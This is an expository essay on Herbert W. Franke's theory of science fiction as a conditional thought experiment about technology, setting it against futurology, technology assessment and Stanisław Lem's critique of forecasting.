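# Herbert W. Franke on science fiction as a thought experiment about technology

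## Who Franke was and where he set out his views

Herbert W. Franke (1927–2022) was an Austrian physicist, computer artist and science fiction writer. Alongside his novels and stories, he published essays, non-fiction books and interviews between 1959 and 2022 explaining what he thought science fiction was good for. He regarded it as a kind of thought experiment in which the writer imagines that a technology exists, works out how it would affect the people who live with it, and lets readers judge the result before the technology is real.

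### Physics, machines and caves

Franke received his doctorate in theoretical physics from the University of Vienna in 1950, with a dissertation on electron optics, which focuses beams of electrons much as a lens focuses light. In *About Myself*, a short self-portrait from 1978, he calls the field "a technical science whose main goal is to make the invisible visible", and he traces most of his later work to the same goal.

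Physics at Vienna still counted as a branch of philosophy, so doctoral candidates also had to pass an oral examination in philosophy. Looking for a suitable course, Franke opened the door to a lecture attended by some 2,000 students, heard the words "the soul of the atom" and left. He chose instead a course taught in a tiny room by Victor Kraft, one of the last members of the Vienna Circle still at the university. The Circle was a group of philosophers, mathematicians and physicists who had tried between the wars to hold philosophy to the standards of logic and science. Franke told the art historian Charlotte Kent in *Herbert W. Franke with Charlotte Kent* (2022) that philosophy was never his favourite subject, but he kept the Circle's taste for clear definitions and analytical method.

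He then made his living as a freelance writer, at first mainly of non-fiction about caves, chemistry and scientific images. "My bread and butter was writing", he told Anika Meier in *Technology Is Not a Threat to Art* (2022), and he had to offer publishers more than they would take. From the early 1960s he dictated his novels into a tape recorder at about ten manuscript pages a day, and secretaries from a nearby film company typed them up. The Center for Art and Media in Karlsruhe now holds 1,800 of his manuscripts, so any list of his writing on science fiction will be incomplete.

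In 1954 Franke began to make art with X-ray machines. Franz Raimann, a friend from his student days, built him an analogue computer to calculate wave forms, which he photographed from a screen. He started using digital computers in the late 1960s. His book *Computergraphik – Computerkunst* (1971), published in English as *Computer Graphics – Computer Art*, was an early survey of the field, and he taught "cybernetic aesthetics" at the University of Munich from 1973 to 1997. He also explored caves, for up to fourteen days at a stretch.

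For decades Franke kept his work as an artist, a caver and a novelist separate. His self-portrait opens with the three CVs in his desk, one for the people who knew him in each role. When asked what connected these roles, he chose the words "scientist and cybernetician".

### The market he entered around 1960

In Franke's youth, German readers had "future novels" (*Zukunftsromane*), a domestic genre in the tradition of Jules Verne that focused on new machines. Its best-known author was Hans Dominik, an engineer. American science fiction was hard to find, and Franke told Meier that its authors still appeared only sporadically on the German market when he began to write professionally.

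Early on, Franke also read the fantastic literature of Prague, by Franz Kafka, Gustav Meyrink and Leo Perutz. The Nazi regime had banned it, but a librarian let him have it anyway. He loved the wonder in it, but he told Kent it disturbed him that the stories offered no logical explanation of their events. He wanted the fantastic explained scientifically. The Prague writers had no interest in doing this, and the German future novel did it mostly for gadgets.

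The Viennese cultural magazine *Neue Wege* printed Franke's first science fiction stories in the early 1950s. Goldmann of Munich published his first book of fiction, *Der grüne Komet* ("The Green Comet"), in 1960. It contained sixty-four very short stories by his own count, and two novels followed in 1961. According to the literary scholar Hans Esselborn, in *Literary Pioneer Herbert W. Franke*, the book's series was the first to present the Anglo-American kind of science fiction in Germany, and it later displaced the Dominik type. But Goldmann still sold Franke's novels as "utopian-technical", and the label "science fiction novel" became standard only when he moved to Suhrkamp, a leading literary house, in the 1970s.

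Franke was both a writer and an editor in this market. He edited Goldmann's series in the 1960s and continued to edit science fiction through the 1970s. He made a point of bringing in authors from Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania, and felt especially close to the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. In *Entre dos bloques ideológicos*, Campoamor Stursberg counts both this editorial work and his fiction among Franke's decisive contributions to the genre.

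Critics credit Franke with two changes to science fiction. According to Esselborn, he took the political dystopia of Zamyatin and Orwell, in which the bad order does not change, and made change possible by allowing for escape and resistance. He also made the computer a means of governing people and simulating reality for them, well before American cyberpunk. Esselborn is sympathetic to Franke's work: he co-edits Franke's collected science fiction and wrote this appraisal for the website of the foundation that bears Franke's name. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Franke, Herbert W* has no such tie and calls Franke's manner "somewhat dry", but it also places him among the first contemporary German writers in the genre whose work ranked with that in English.

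Franke can reasonably be called one of the first to write German stories for a commercial science fiction series that reviewers took seriously as a literature of ideas. In June 1960, a reviewer in *Welt am Sonntag* found more ideas in almost every story than in a whole book by Isaac Asimov. Franke himself made a broader claim, telling Kent that *Der grüne Komet* was the first German-language science fiction after the Second World War. But Franz Werfel's *Stern der Ungeborenen*, a novel set a hundred thousand years in the future, had appeared in 1946, Ernst Jünger's *Heliopolis* in 1949 and Arno Schmidt's *Die Gelehrtenrepublik* in 1957. Those authors wrote for the literary public and did not found a genre.

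### Cybernetics and futurology

In his essays, Franke assumes that the reader knows two fields that were fashionable at the time but now get much less public attention.

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in 1948. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its last action, compares it with a target, and uses the difference to correct its next action. A thermostat controls room temperature this way, and the body controls blood sugar the same way. Many cyberneticians thought an economy or a public administration could also be described in these terms. On that view, a society can be modelled, and a computer that gathers data about citizens and adjusts their circumstances is a regulator in the technical sense.

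Franke first applied the approach to art. He combined it with information theory, which measures how much information a message contains, and with the work of Helmar Frank, a mathematician and educator who studied how people take in information. The communications engineer Karl Steinbuch encouraged him. Franke called the resulting theory a rational aesthetics. He meant it to cover every art, including literature, since all works of art reach people through the senses and have to be processed by the brain. When he discusses science fiction, he therefore usually asks how a story affects its reader, and much less often whether it is beautiful or where it stands in literary history.

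Futurology, also called futures research, is the systematic study of possible futures. The political scientist Ossip K. Flechtheim named it. A historical sketch in *zur debatte* (2017) describes it as a new science of the 1950s and 1960s whose practitioners spoke of "futures" in the plural because they believed that people could choose and shape them. They also placed striking trust in prediction, which the sketch attributes to exaggerated optimism about technology. Governments in the 1960s believed in long-range planning and listened to them. This confidence was weakening by about 1970, some years before the first oil crisis.

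In West Germany, people debated how the new field of futures research related to fiction. *Notwendigkeit und Grenzen der Zukunftsforschung* ("Necessity and Limits of Futures Research", 1969) firmly distinguishes the novels of Verne, Wells, Orwell and Huxley, which rested on imagination even where later events bore them out, from a newer body of writing with a claim to be scientific. This writing was only about five years old but growing fast. Franke spent much of his career working between fiction and futures research. He was active in the new field and thought that novelists had something to contribute to it.

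### The texts in order of date

The following are the main places where Franke discusses science fiction or the future outside his stories.

- 1959: a non-fiction book, the earliest of these texts, from the years when futurology was just forming. In a newspaper interview of the same year he predicted that automata would come to dominate graphic art.
- 1970: a second non-fiction book that deals with the future, written as trust in prediction was starting to fail. In the same year he published popular articles on the cyborg, a being part human and part machine. Art Meets Science's *Herbert W. Franke's Cyborg from 1970* traces them to his chapter in a volume in which scientists discussed Erich von Däniken's theories about ancient astronauts. Versions for the magazines *Quick* and *hobby* followed.
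- 1971: an article in *Angewandte Informatik* ("Applied Informatics"), a journal for computing specialists.
- 1972: "Literatur der technischen Welt" ("Literature of the Technical World"), an essay in *Science-fiction* (1972), a collection on the theory and history of the genre that the Munich publisher Fink brought out in a series of university paperbacks.
- 1978: *About Myself*, the self-portrait, two pages or so in which he gives his reasons for writing science fiction next to his reasons for making computer art and exploring caves.
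- 1982: contributions to *Polaris 6* (1982), which Franz Rottensteiner edited for Suhrkamp as a science fiction almanac. Rottensteiner dedicated the volume to Franke, and the cover shows a mathematical ornament by Franke and his collaborator Horst Helbig.
- 1983: an interview with Thomas M. Loock, *Herbert W. Franke (geb. 1927)*, in a yearbook of German science fiction.
- 1987: an essay in a collection that Olaf Spittel edited in East Germany. Franke already had readers there, since a publisher in East Berlin had issued a volume of his stories in 1978.
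- 2018: an interview, from his early nineties.
- 2022: a run of interviews in the last months of his life, when a retrospective in Linz and the market for digital art had made him suddenly well known.

The title of Franke's 1982 essay *Science-fiction und technische Intelligenz*, published in *Polaris 6*, is probably better translated as "Science fiction and the technical professions". In the German of the time, *Intelligenz* was also the word for the educated professions as a social group, and *technische Intelligenz* meant engineers, scientists and others with technical training, though an English speaker might take the title to refer to machine intelligence. Franke's phrase "controlled fantasy", his name for imagination that stays connected to reality while remaining fantastic, comes from the same almanac. The foundation's website prints the sentence containing it as a motto above Esselborn's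 appraisal and credits *Polaris 6* without naming the contribution, so it is unclear whether the phrase comes from this essay.

Franke's 2022 interviews cover quite different subjects. The press list of his foundation, Art Meets Science, includes Dominik Irtenkauf's interview in the online magazine *Telepolis* on 23 April, about how Franke came to science fiction and what part it plays in society. The headline is a quotation from Franke that translates as "I never intended to change the world. I wanted to hint at problems." Martin Wolf's interview for the technology site *Golem*, on 7 May, covers virtual worlds and the surveillance state, under a headline meaning roughly that the world will be different but no better. Georg Bak and the artist Casey Reas asked mainly about computer art. So did Kent and Meier, whose conversations with him date from June, but both also got him to talk about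 his novels. Becker and Sohn (2024) include another "short utopian conversation" with him, which has no firm date, in *König von Deutschland*, a book of talks about the future of Germany.

*About Myself* and the interviews with Kent and Meier are available online in full in English. For the two non-fiction books and the essays of 1971, 1972, 1982 and 1987, this report relies on passages quoted by other writers instead of the complete texts. These passages are weaker evidence of Franke's views because a quotation seldom shows what he was replying to or how he later qualified the point.

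The late interviews, by contrast, are complete, but they are the recollections of a man of 94 or 95 about work he had done half a century before. In June 2022 he told Kent that *Der Orchideenkäfig* ("The Orchid Cage") was his first novel, and in the same month he told Meier that it was his second, after *Das Gedankennetz* ("The Mind Net"). Both came out in 1961, and the order doesn't matter here. But where Franke says in 2022 that he had foreseen something in 1960, the stories and essays of the time are better evidence.

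His theory of science fiction had a reputation of its own by then. In a review of his 2004 novel *Sphinx_2*, *Die Zeit* distinguished the theory from more playful accounts of the genre by its "pedagogical seriousness". Franke himself, in *About Myself*, defends writing science fiction primarily as a form of teaching, because many young people first meet questions about the future there.

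## How Franke thought science fiction works as a thought experiment

Franke set out the argument in his 1972 essay "Literature of the Technical World". He argued that technical progress brings conflicts. People have to decide whether to introduce a technology or how to restrict it, often before anyone has seen its effects. Franke thought fiction could help with such decisions, although he did not claim to predict the future. In his account, the novelist builds a model, a simplified imagined world in which somebody has already taken the disputed measure, and plays through its effects on the people living there. The story's lesson concerns the decision that is still open in the reader's own world.

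The reasoning is conditional. If we adopted a certain measure, life could look a certain way. Unlike a forecast, this reasoning doesn't fail if the imagined world never arrives, which is why Franke could refuse to forecast and still think his novels informative. The novelist succeeds if readers dislike the imagined world enough to prevent the measure that would lead to it.

*Die Glasfalle* ("The Glass Trap", 1962) can serve as an example. In Esselborn's summary, a military dictatorship rules after a nuclear war and can cover up the shortages only with drugs. Franke assumes this use of drugs and leaves the reader to judge whether any shortage could justify it. Readers need not treat the book as an estimate of how likely such a regime is.

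Franke wrote in his 1972 essay that the science fiction author takes the possibilities of natural science as a guide instead of the history of mankind, and is therefore "much freer" in ideas and conclusions than the humanist writer, who mostly looks to the past. He thought humanity had reached a turning point and needed to see its picture of the world as one among others. Bendfeldt (2023) quotes Franke's comparison of the two kinds of writer, which flatters science fiction, in *Literatur des Möglichen*, a Kiel dissertation on modern physics and literature. The title is a phrase Franke later used for science fiction, "literature of the possible", but the dissertation also covers Daniel Kehlmann and Clemens J. Setz, who are not known as science fiction writers.

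The phrase appears in "Science-fiction – Grenzen und Möglichkeiten" ("Science Fiction: Limits and Possibilities"), one of Franke's essays in *Polaris 6* (1982). There he expects good science fiction to do more than teach a lesson about one decision. He writes that it trains flexible thinking and leads readers to see that rules and values they had thought absolute are relative. He calls it the prototype of a literature that is "not affirmative", meaning that it does not reinforce readers' acceptance of the order they live under. He puts content first, but adds that experimental forms often suit science fiction ideas. Testing whether science fiction trains flexible thinking would require comparing how people handle unfamiliar problems before and after reading such novels. Bendfeldt, whose interest is literary, reports the claim without testing it.

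### Inner logic and controlled fantasy

Franke wanted science fiction to have an inner logic, in which events follow from what the author has assumed, because readers can't learn anything from a model if its builder can change the rules halfway through. He had found this logic lacking in the Prague writers he read when young, who didn't explain the wonders in their stories.

Consistency alone is a weak requirement, since a writer can make a world of witches consistent. Franke's "controlled fantasy" must also be tied to reality. He writes that such thinking "does not slip into phantasmagoria".

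It is hard to say how close Franke's "connection with reality" has to be, but it seems to lie more in reasoning like a scientist than in loyalty to known physics. In *Transpluto*, a novel Franke published in the same year, a crew sets out for Alpha Centauri expecting 4.3 light years of empty space. At the edge of the solar system they meet a planet that should not exist according to any observation or calculation, and constants of nature vary around it. One of the crew asks whether there might also be things that are physically impossible. Bendfeldt writes that the rational sciences set the only limit to science fiction as Franke understood it. That sounds odd for such a book, but the characters go on reasoning like scientists. They compare what they see with what theory predicted, conclude that the theory has gaps, and plan a second, better prepared expedition.

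That is a generous standard, and it suits some of Franke's purposes better than others. A story with invented physics can shake a reader's confidence in a fixed picture of the world. But to explore the effects of a real measure, a story needs a world enough like ours for those effects to carry over. A writer who changes the laws of nature, or people's ordinary motives, can tell a consistent story but cannot know which of its consequences would hold in the real world.

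### Five metres and two degrees

In his 1978 self-portrait, Franke uses an example to explain why one might write a story instead of a scientific report. If the sea level changes by five metres, or the temperature by two degrees, he asks, "What does that really mean?" Few readers can do anything with descriptions in formulas, he argues, but a science fiction story makes figures that would otherwise remain abstract concrete by showing how they affect people's fates.

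Besides making a number vivid, this concretisation raises questions that the number alone can't settle. A novelist who wants to use the five metres has to choose a town, put somebody in a house below the new waterline, and decide where that person goes and who takes them in. A scientist can publish the figure without asking these questions, but a novelist can't write the story without answering them. The reader therefore gets good questions along with invented answers, and the story itself rarely shows which is which.

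Franke's educational reason for writing science fiction depends on its accuracy. If young people first meet questions about the future in science fiction, it matters whether they find real issues or "pseudo-knowledge and fantasies". People had often advised him to teach through non-fiction instead, but he thought this would help little because far more people read science fiction. He gives no sales figures, but he had made much of his living from non-fiction and knew that market.

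His characters are less strict about accuracy than he is. Curt Longson, the physicist in *Transpluto*, considers the twentieth century's books about space travel scientifically almost worthless, yet they kept minds alert for the expeditions that followed. His crewmate Frederik Danner read everything on the subject, including "a whole lot of nonsense", took it all for reality, and became a space traveller. If Franke meant this as a comment on his own trade, it suggests that a young reader can benefit even from pseudo-knowledge, which somewhat weakens the warning in the self-portrait.

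In his 1978 self-portrait, Franke first makes an educational argument, then asks himself whether teaching is really what drives him. He answers that there is something else too: a thought experiment, a breaking of limits, the creation of fantastic worlds. Here "thought experiment" refers as much to a pleasure of writing as to a method, which he describes in the 1972 essay.

### Coarse models first

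Every model leaves things out, and many of the experts Franke knew thought this disqualified popular accounts of science. He disagreed, drawing on the study of perception and thinking. He argued that people can take in only so much complexity at once, and that they always move from simple mental pictures to more complicated ones, even when they don't notice it.

For support, Franke quotes Helmar Frank, whose work on how people take in information had shaped his theory of art. Under Frank's rule of successive models, from a book on cybernetics and philosophy, one may approach reality through a series of models if one refines them step by step. A rough approximation is therefore a legitimate start, as long as it can be refined. A school drawing of atoms as little balls is acceptable if a pupil can later replace the balls with something better. Franke regards visual images as models too, and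 requires only that they represent the events behind them in a workable way.

In the self-portrait, Franke applies the rule to the public communication of science. Extending it to novels is an interpretation, but a small step, since he had called stories models six years earlier. On this reading, a novel about a flooded coast is a first approximation that its readers may improve on.

The proviso about refinement is hard for fiction to meet. Physicists refine a model by measuring where it goes wrong. A novel usually doesn't change after publication, and the next writer can't learn from the book itself which part to correct. Refinement would have to come from a reader who goes on to study the subject or a second novelist who disagrees with the first. Franke's educational argument relies on the reader. He doesn't explain how novelists would refine one another's models, and literary history gives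 little reason to expect later novels on a theme to come closer to the truth than earlier ones.

### Fiction as technology assessment

In 1995, Karlheinz Steinmüller, a futures researcher and science fiction writer, read Franke's argument as a description of technology assessment that includes social and emotional aspects. Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely social effects to inform decisions about it.

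The journal *TATuP* devoted an issue to science fiction and technology assessment in July 2026. Its introduction, Mehnert's *Exploring technologies through imaginary worlds*, describes the main task of technology assessment as bringing knowledge about consequences into decisions early, judging technologies from society's point of view, and helping to resolve conflicts over them. Franke's 1972 essay also starts from conflict and considers a decision not yet taken. Steinmüller later used the term "narrative technology assessment", which Mehnert adopts.

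The methods differ much more. Assessors usually write several scenarios, which must be plausible, comprehensible and comparable so that a decision-maker can see what changes between them. In Mehnert's account, a science fiction writer explores what is imaginable by designing a single world in as much detail as possible, without claiming that it is plausible. Franke's "literature of the possible" is stricter, but a possible world can still be very unlikely. Steinmüller's reading therefore fits what Franke wanted to find out better than it fits his proposed method.

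Recent practitioners support Steinmüller's point about emotion. Eschrich, Finn and Wylie (2026), in *Seven science fictional affordances for technology assessment*, describe books that their centre at Arizona State University has made with novelists, artists and experts. They argue that motives and feelings matter a great deal in the politics of technology and that traditional assessment often underplays them. One of their examples is Carter Meland's story "Generating Hope", set in an alternative Cold War America where families keep small sealed containers of nuclear waste in or near their homes as a civic duty. Discussions about where to store such waste usually focus on jobs, radiation risks and compensation. A planner who considered only those would overlook patriotism, which is the deciding factor in Meland's story.

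### The author decides the outcome

According to Esselborn, one of Franke's recurring themes is that total provision and entertainment seem to make people happy but in reality disempower them. Franke's novels can't establish this causal claim, because he chose to make his citizens passive, whereas a laboratory experiment can give a result the experimenter did not want. Another writer could start from the same provision and, with equally consistent inner logic, describe people who use their free time to take up politics.

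Franke's own work gives some support to the objection. In his novels of the 1960s, the situation seems hopeless and the characters can only escape. In those of the 1970s and 1980s, loners or groups resist and have a chance of freeing themselves. Esselborn connects this change with the political situation. If this is right, the endings reflect the mood of the decade in which the novels were published and are not findings about dictatorship.

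Steinmüller distinguishes rational from dramatic models, and the terms suggest a further problem. The builder of a rational model can list the assumptions, change one and compare the results, but a dramatic model needs a conflict to hold the reader's attention. A technology that works quietly and harms nobody makes a poor plot, so even many careful novels taken together would overrepresent disasters.

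A vivid case can also mislead readers about what is typical or what is at stake. Ursula K. Le Guin, whom Mehnert quotes, said that novelists can report only what they have seen and heard in their own time. The critic Fredric Jameson described building such worlds as a deliberate thinning-out of reality, and an author can easily leave out the wrong things. Isabella Hermann, one of the issue's editors, warns that people who take artificial intelligence in fiction too literally lose sight of present problems such as biased algorithms and surveillance. Readers may even draw the opposite of a cautionary lesson. Franke supposed that people would deliberate about the imagined measure, but Martin Cooper, who invented the mobile phone, wanted to build the communicator he saw Captain Kirk use in *Star Trek*, recalling that "to me that was an objective".

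### What Franke could reply

Franke himself answered part of this objection in 1972, when he said that fiction makes no claim to prophecy, so a story can't be faulted for failing to prove what will happen. But a lesson about a decision still depends on how likely the effects are. One can imagine a disaster following from almost any measure, including doing nothing, and a reader who counted every conceivable disaster would have to reject every option.

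Franke's 1982 claim about flexible thinking is more convincing. A story that gets the outcome wrong can still free readers from the belief that present arrangements are the only ones possible. But thinking more flexibly is not enough for them to know what to decide.

Franke also knew that fiction can spread falsehoods, as his remark about pseudo-knowledge shows. His remedy was to put real issues into the stories. This protects readers from bad science, but a scientifically sound story can still mislead them if it is about an unusual case.

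A stronger defence has to be reconstructed for Franke. Some thought experiments establish a point without observation by exposing a contradiction. Galileo asked what would happen if heavy bodies fell faster than light ones and somebody tied a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one down, yet the two together weigh more and should fall faster than the heavy one alone. The contradiction follows from the assumption about falling bodies, so it does not matter that Galileo chose the example himself.

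A novelist can do something similar with a plan. In "Under the Grid", a story by Andrew Dana Hudson that Eschrich and colleagues discuss, Detroit has built the scaffolding for a solar roof and made each property owner responsible for generating power in the space above their plot. Homeowners' associations supervise these spaces. A chronically ill woman uses hers to shelter birds displaced by climate change, and faces eviction. The story shows that a city could adopt clean energy and species protection as goals but have no rule for when they conflict, though it gives no evidence of how often this would happen. A planner can check the draft regulations for such a gap even if they find the plot implausible.

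This kind of help fits Franke's argument best, because it requires only that the case could arise, and the checking happens outside the fiction. Franke comes close to it in *Transpluto*, where a crew member complains that the first expedition carried instruments suited only to what people already knew, a choice that took "a good portion of unimaginativeness". However, this is a character's complaint, and it is about astronomy.

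The other reconstructed reply is that many differing stories limit the influence of any one of them. Grillmayr (2026) observes in *Science-Fiction-Futurologien* that scenarios always come in sets and gain their meaning from comparison, while a story is a work of art and stands alone. But Grillmayr adds that futures researchers also use single stories and characters to notice developments they had missed, and that most of their scenarios rest more on speculation than on calculated probabilities. A reader can treat novels like scenarios and compare three accounts of the same technology.

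The Arizona group deliberately imagines different societies using the same technology. For *Cities of Light* (2021), it divided its contributors into four teams, which each chose a different American city and imagined it running on solar power. In the Chicago story, winter brings too little sun, so people slow down energy-intensive work and return to older ways of storing food. In Portland, a housing shortage worsens the conflict between city and suburbs, and a movement campaigns to legalise illicit generators. Someone who reads both stories is less likely to think that solar power leads to only one kind of society.

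Collecting more stories helps only to the extent that their authors differ. Eschrich and colleagues concede that their contributors, about fifteen to thirty per project, tend to be better off than average and to come from universities and similar institutions. Writers with the same background may share the same blind spots, so a fourth story may miss what the first three missed. Eschrich and colleagues also state that they have not set out to measure how well their approach works or how it affects readers.

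## Whether the future can be predicted or planned

Franke also wrote nonfiction about the future. The Berlin festival transmediale calls him "a scientist and futurologist" in its short biography, *Herbert W. Franke* (2018). Esselborn recalls in his memorial essay for the yearbook *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2023* (Wylutzki and Kettlitz, 2023) that from 1957 Franke's freelance journalism dealt especially with space travel, artificial intelligence and the communications of the future.

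Two of his non-fiction books belong to this work: *... nichts bleibt uns als das Staunen* ("Nothing Is Left to Us but Astonishment", 1959) and *Die unbewältigte Zukunft* ("The Unmastered Future", 1970), which he wrote with Emil Heinz Graul. The second title plays on *unbewältigte Vergangenheit* ("unmastered past"), a phrase well known in West Germany for the Nazi past that the country had not come to terms with. Graul and Franke presumably meant that their contemporaries were avoiding the future in the same way.

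Together, the two books criticise German education and claim that people can shape the future. They also express trust in planning techniques, mathematical modelling and operations research. The criticism is consistent with this trust, because a country can't plan with mathematics if too few people learn it.

Operations research uses mathematical models to choose between courses of action, and it grew out of military planning in the Second World War. A planner lists the available choices, the limits on them, such as money or staff, and a measure of success, then calculates which permitted choice scores best. Suppose a West German state in 1970 wanted to know how many secondary teachers to train. It could estimate the number of pupils in 1980 quite well, because those children were already born. For 1990 it had to assume a birth rate, and births in West Germany fell by more than two fifths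 between 1964 and 1975. It was harder still to predict what the pupils of 1990 would need to learn, which the state could not work out by calculating staff numbers.

Graul and Franke thought much as the planners of their time did. *Notwendigkeit und Grenzen der Zukunftsforschung*, published a year before their book, traces futurology's strongest impetus to the growing need for short-, medium- and long-term planning in business, politics and society. People planned even where planning was officially frowned upon. The historical sketch in *zur debatte* describes the mood more critically as *Steuerungseuphorie*, or euphoria about steering.

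### The conversation of 2018

According to *Was würdest du machen, wenn du König von Deutschland wärst?* ("What Would You Do If You Were King of Germany?"; Becker and Sohn, 2021), the business journalist Gunnar Sohn had the "short utopian conversation" with Franke in 2018, when the University of Art and Design in Karlsruhe gave Franke an honorary doctorate. Franke was ninety at the time, as ZKM's *Honorary Doctorate to Herbert W. Franke* (2018) dates the ceremony to 14 February.

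Sohn asked Franke which future he personally saw. In the printed answer, Franke strictly denies that we can foretell *die Kunst*, "art", and adds that technology can lead in very different directions. He almost certainly said *die Zukunft*, "the future", since that was the question. The error hardly affects his meaning, because he says plainly later in the conversation that he cannot foretell the future.

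Franke then rejected as nonsense the idea that science fiction authors should get together and agree on a single future. He thought the genre was valuable because it describes the most varied possibilities. Presumably he reasoned that if nobody can foretell the future, writers who agree on one only examine that possibility and neglect the rest. If someone could foretell it, agreement among writers might be a sign of progress, as it is among physicists who measure the same constant.

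Others still look for predictions in science fiction. Grillmayr cites a November 2018 magazine headline about Nike and Boeing paying science fiction writers "to Predict Their Futures". Esselborn, in the memorial essay, credits Franke with anticipating many later developments, including the virtual metaverse. In Franke's own view, such correct predictions are irrelevant. Anyone judging his foresight by them would also have to count what he got wrong.

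Franke had already denied that fiction was prophecy in 1972, two years after his book with Graul, so the 2018 conversation with Sohn does not simply show him retreating from his earlier optimism in old age. His confidence in planning does seem to have faded, though. When Sohn hypothetically offered him the throne of Germany, he replied that the task would overtax him and that he would probably decline. Sohn also asked whether schools should experiment more with digital tools, since so much about technology is unforeseeable. Franke talked about raising human intelligence instead of repeating his old complaint about education.

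### Shaping without predicting

Franke's cybernetics offers one way to reconcile the claims that people can shape the future and that they can't predict it. A thermostat can control a room's temperature without a weather forecast because heating reliably warms the room, the sensor registers the change soon enough, and being a degree off for a few minutes does no harm. A government that introduces a technology in one town, watches what happens and then corrects its rules works in much the same way.

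Even a thermostat depends on a conditional prediction, that the temperature will rise if the heating comes on. Planning needs many such predictions. Franke's position is therefore coherent if he ruled out only unconditional forecasts, such as what life will be like in 2050, and his account of stories as models suggests that he did. But his remark that technology can lead in the most varied directions also makes conditional predictions less certain. If the same measure could have five quite different results, knowing that we can take it does not tell us how to shape the future.

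Feedback helps little when the damage comes before it. In *Summa technologiae* (1964), his long essay on possible technologies, Stanisław Lem points out that none of the discoverers of atomic energy intended the destruction of life on Earth, which their discovery made possible. Nobody could withdraw the discovery once that danger was clear.

Fiction might add something to operations research here. Esselborn reports in the yearbook that Franke saw science fiction's main task as exploring the often unexpected and unwanted consequences of technical innovations. A planner's calculation includes only the effects that somebody has thought of, and usually only those for which there are figures. A novelist also has to think of an effect first, but can describe it without figures.

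At the end of the conversation, Franke told Sohn that if he was asking about expectations, the unpleasant development seemed likelier. This is a very weak forecast, which gives no event or date but ranks two kinds of future by probability. Franke could make it without being able to foretell what will happen, just as a doctor may not know what a heavy smoker will die of and still expect an early death.

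The doctor, however, has statistics about smokers, while Franke gave Sohn no grounds for his view. People don't change their societies at random, so it isn't supported by the argument a physicist might make, that undirected change will probably make a complicated system worse because it has far more ways to fail than to work. Disasters may also have come to mind more easily because Franke had spent nearly sixty years inventing plots. He set no deadline and didn't define "unpleasant", so it is hard to imagine an event that would prove him wrong.

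### Lem's case against the futurologists

Lem had objected to much bolder forecasts than this one. In his March 1976 foreword to the German edition of *Summa technologiae*, he argued that every period sees its own present reflected when it looks into the future. While history moved slowly, the mirror was flat and people expected more of the same. The first American futurologists then held up a magnifying mirror, which exaggerated prosperity, production and invention, as well as conflicts such as the nuclear wars that interested the strategist Herman Kahn.

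By 1976, Lem wrote, these optimistic forecasts had vanished. He asked what had become of the "post-industrial" society of Kahn and the sociologist Daniel Bell, now that the United States had a budget deficit of 70 billion dollars, and of the well-fed world that the economist Fritz Baade had expected. The latest forecasts, in his view, magnified current crises so much that they predicted the end of the world. Lem was too quick to dismiss Bell, since work in rich countries did keep moving from factories to services. But his main point holds, because forecasters had gone from predicting abundance to predicting catastrophe within a few years, and they seem to have been following the mood of the day.

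Lem thought they would have failed even with better data, because history is not a process that allows foresight. He compared it to a game in which the players, the surroundings and the rules change during play. We can calculate the odds at dice because the dice and the rules stay the same. Biological evolution is unpredictable in Lem's sense, and history is more so, because culture and technology keep changing what people try to do and can do.

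Franke found support in the philosopher Karl Popper, who rejected "historicism", the belief that history follows reliable laws. Popper's best-known argument is that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. This applies especially to forecasts about technology.

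Lem also accused futurologists of never returning to their failed forecasts. Unless they compare their predictions with what happened, as meteorologists can, they can't correct their methods, and the public can't distinguish skill from luck. Lem's criticism is notable because futurologists often admired cybernetics, which studies how systems use feedback. In the first chapter of *Summa technologiae*, he suggests testing whatever currently passes for a faithful picture of the future by leaving it in a drawer for a few years. He left his own text unchanged for the German edition, so readers could test it the same way.

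Despite all this, Lem kept thinking about the future. He wrote that making out the outlines of distant possibilities is "more than nothing", even if nobody can say how probable they are. Franke gave Sohn a very similar answer. Both men also distrusted consensus. Lem mocked the belief that collective work gives the most perfect results, a belief he thought had produced futurology, and Franke didn't want novelists to agree on a future.

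Lem and Franke differed over where to find their models. Lem thought we could learn nothing about the future from people's past or their present hopes and fears, so he took natural evolution as his model. Franke started from conflicts between technology and society that his readers could already recognise. This makes his novels mirrors in Lem's sense. Esselborn's essay offers some evidence for this by tracing Franke's imagined dictatorships and consumer societies to his youth under the Nazis, when he served in the labour service and the military, and to the West German prosperity that followed.

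The objection is weaker against Franke than against Kahn. A novelist who wants readers to think about a decision they face now has good reason to magnify the present, provided nobody takes the result for a forecast. The objection is more serious for the trust placed in planning in 1970. Operations research works best when the options and the measure of success stay fixed while the plan is carried out, as they usually do for next year's railway timetable. Lem would expect both to change over thirty years.

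### Steinmüller's objection to Lem

Karlheinz Steinmüller objects that Lem ignored newer, participatory methods of futures research, in which the people whom a decision affects help work out the possible futures. A well-known German example is the future workshop, which the writer Robert Jungk developed. Participants first collect their complaints about the present, then imagine improvements without worrying about obstacles, and finally look for something they can carry out.

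The objection describes the field fairly, but it doesn't refute Lem's argument about foresight. A workshop of citizens can't predict future discoveries any better than Kahn could. Such methods escape Lem's criticism mainly because they serve another purpose. Anyone who hopes to shape the future needs to know what people want, and people's hopes and fears are good evidence of that, even if they may be poor evidence of what will happen.

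Franke's claim that the future can be shaped puts him closer to Steinmüller here than to Lem. But the techniques he trusted in 1970 were tools for experts. In operations research, somebody has to choose the measure of success before the calculation begins, and the mathematics doesn't determine who. Franke's novelist also works alone, and the public only reads about the imagined world once it is finished. A participatory researcher would want the public involved earlier, when somebody decides which possibilities deserve attention.

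### Where futures research and fiction meet

Esselborn thinks the old quarrel between futures research and fiction largely has no basis anymore. He told Becker and Sohn that futures research has become very modest and now offers only scenarios of how things might go. He sees this as common ground with literature, which also devises scenarios but has to tell an exciting story as well.

Science fiction overlaps with scenario planning, but most novels leave out something a planner needs, which is how their future came about. Grillmayr quotes the political scientist Sascha Meinert, who describes a scenario as a narrative of a possible future situation that also shows how we got there from today. Franke begins after somebody has already put a measure into effect. That is enough to ask whether we would want to live with the result, but planners also need to know at which points they could still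 change course.

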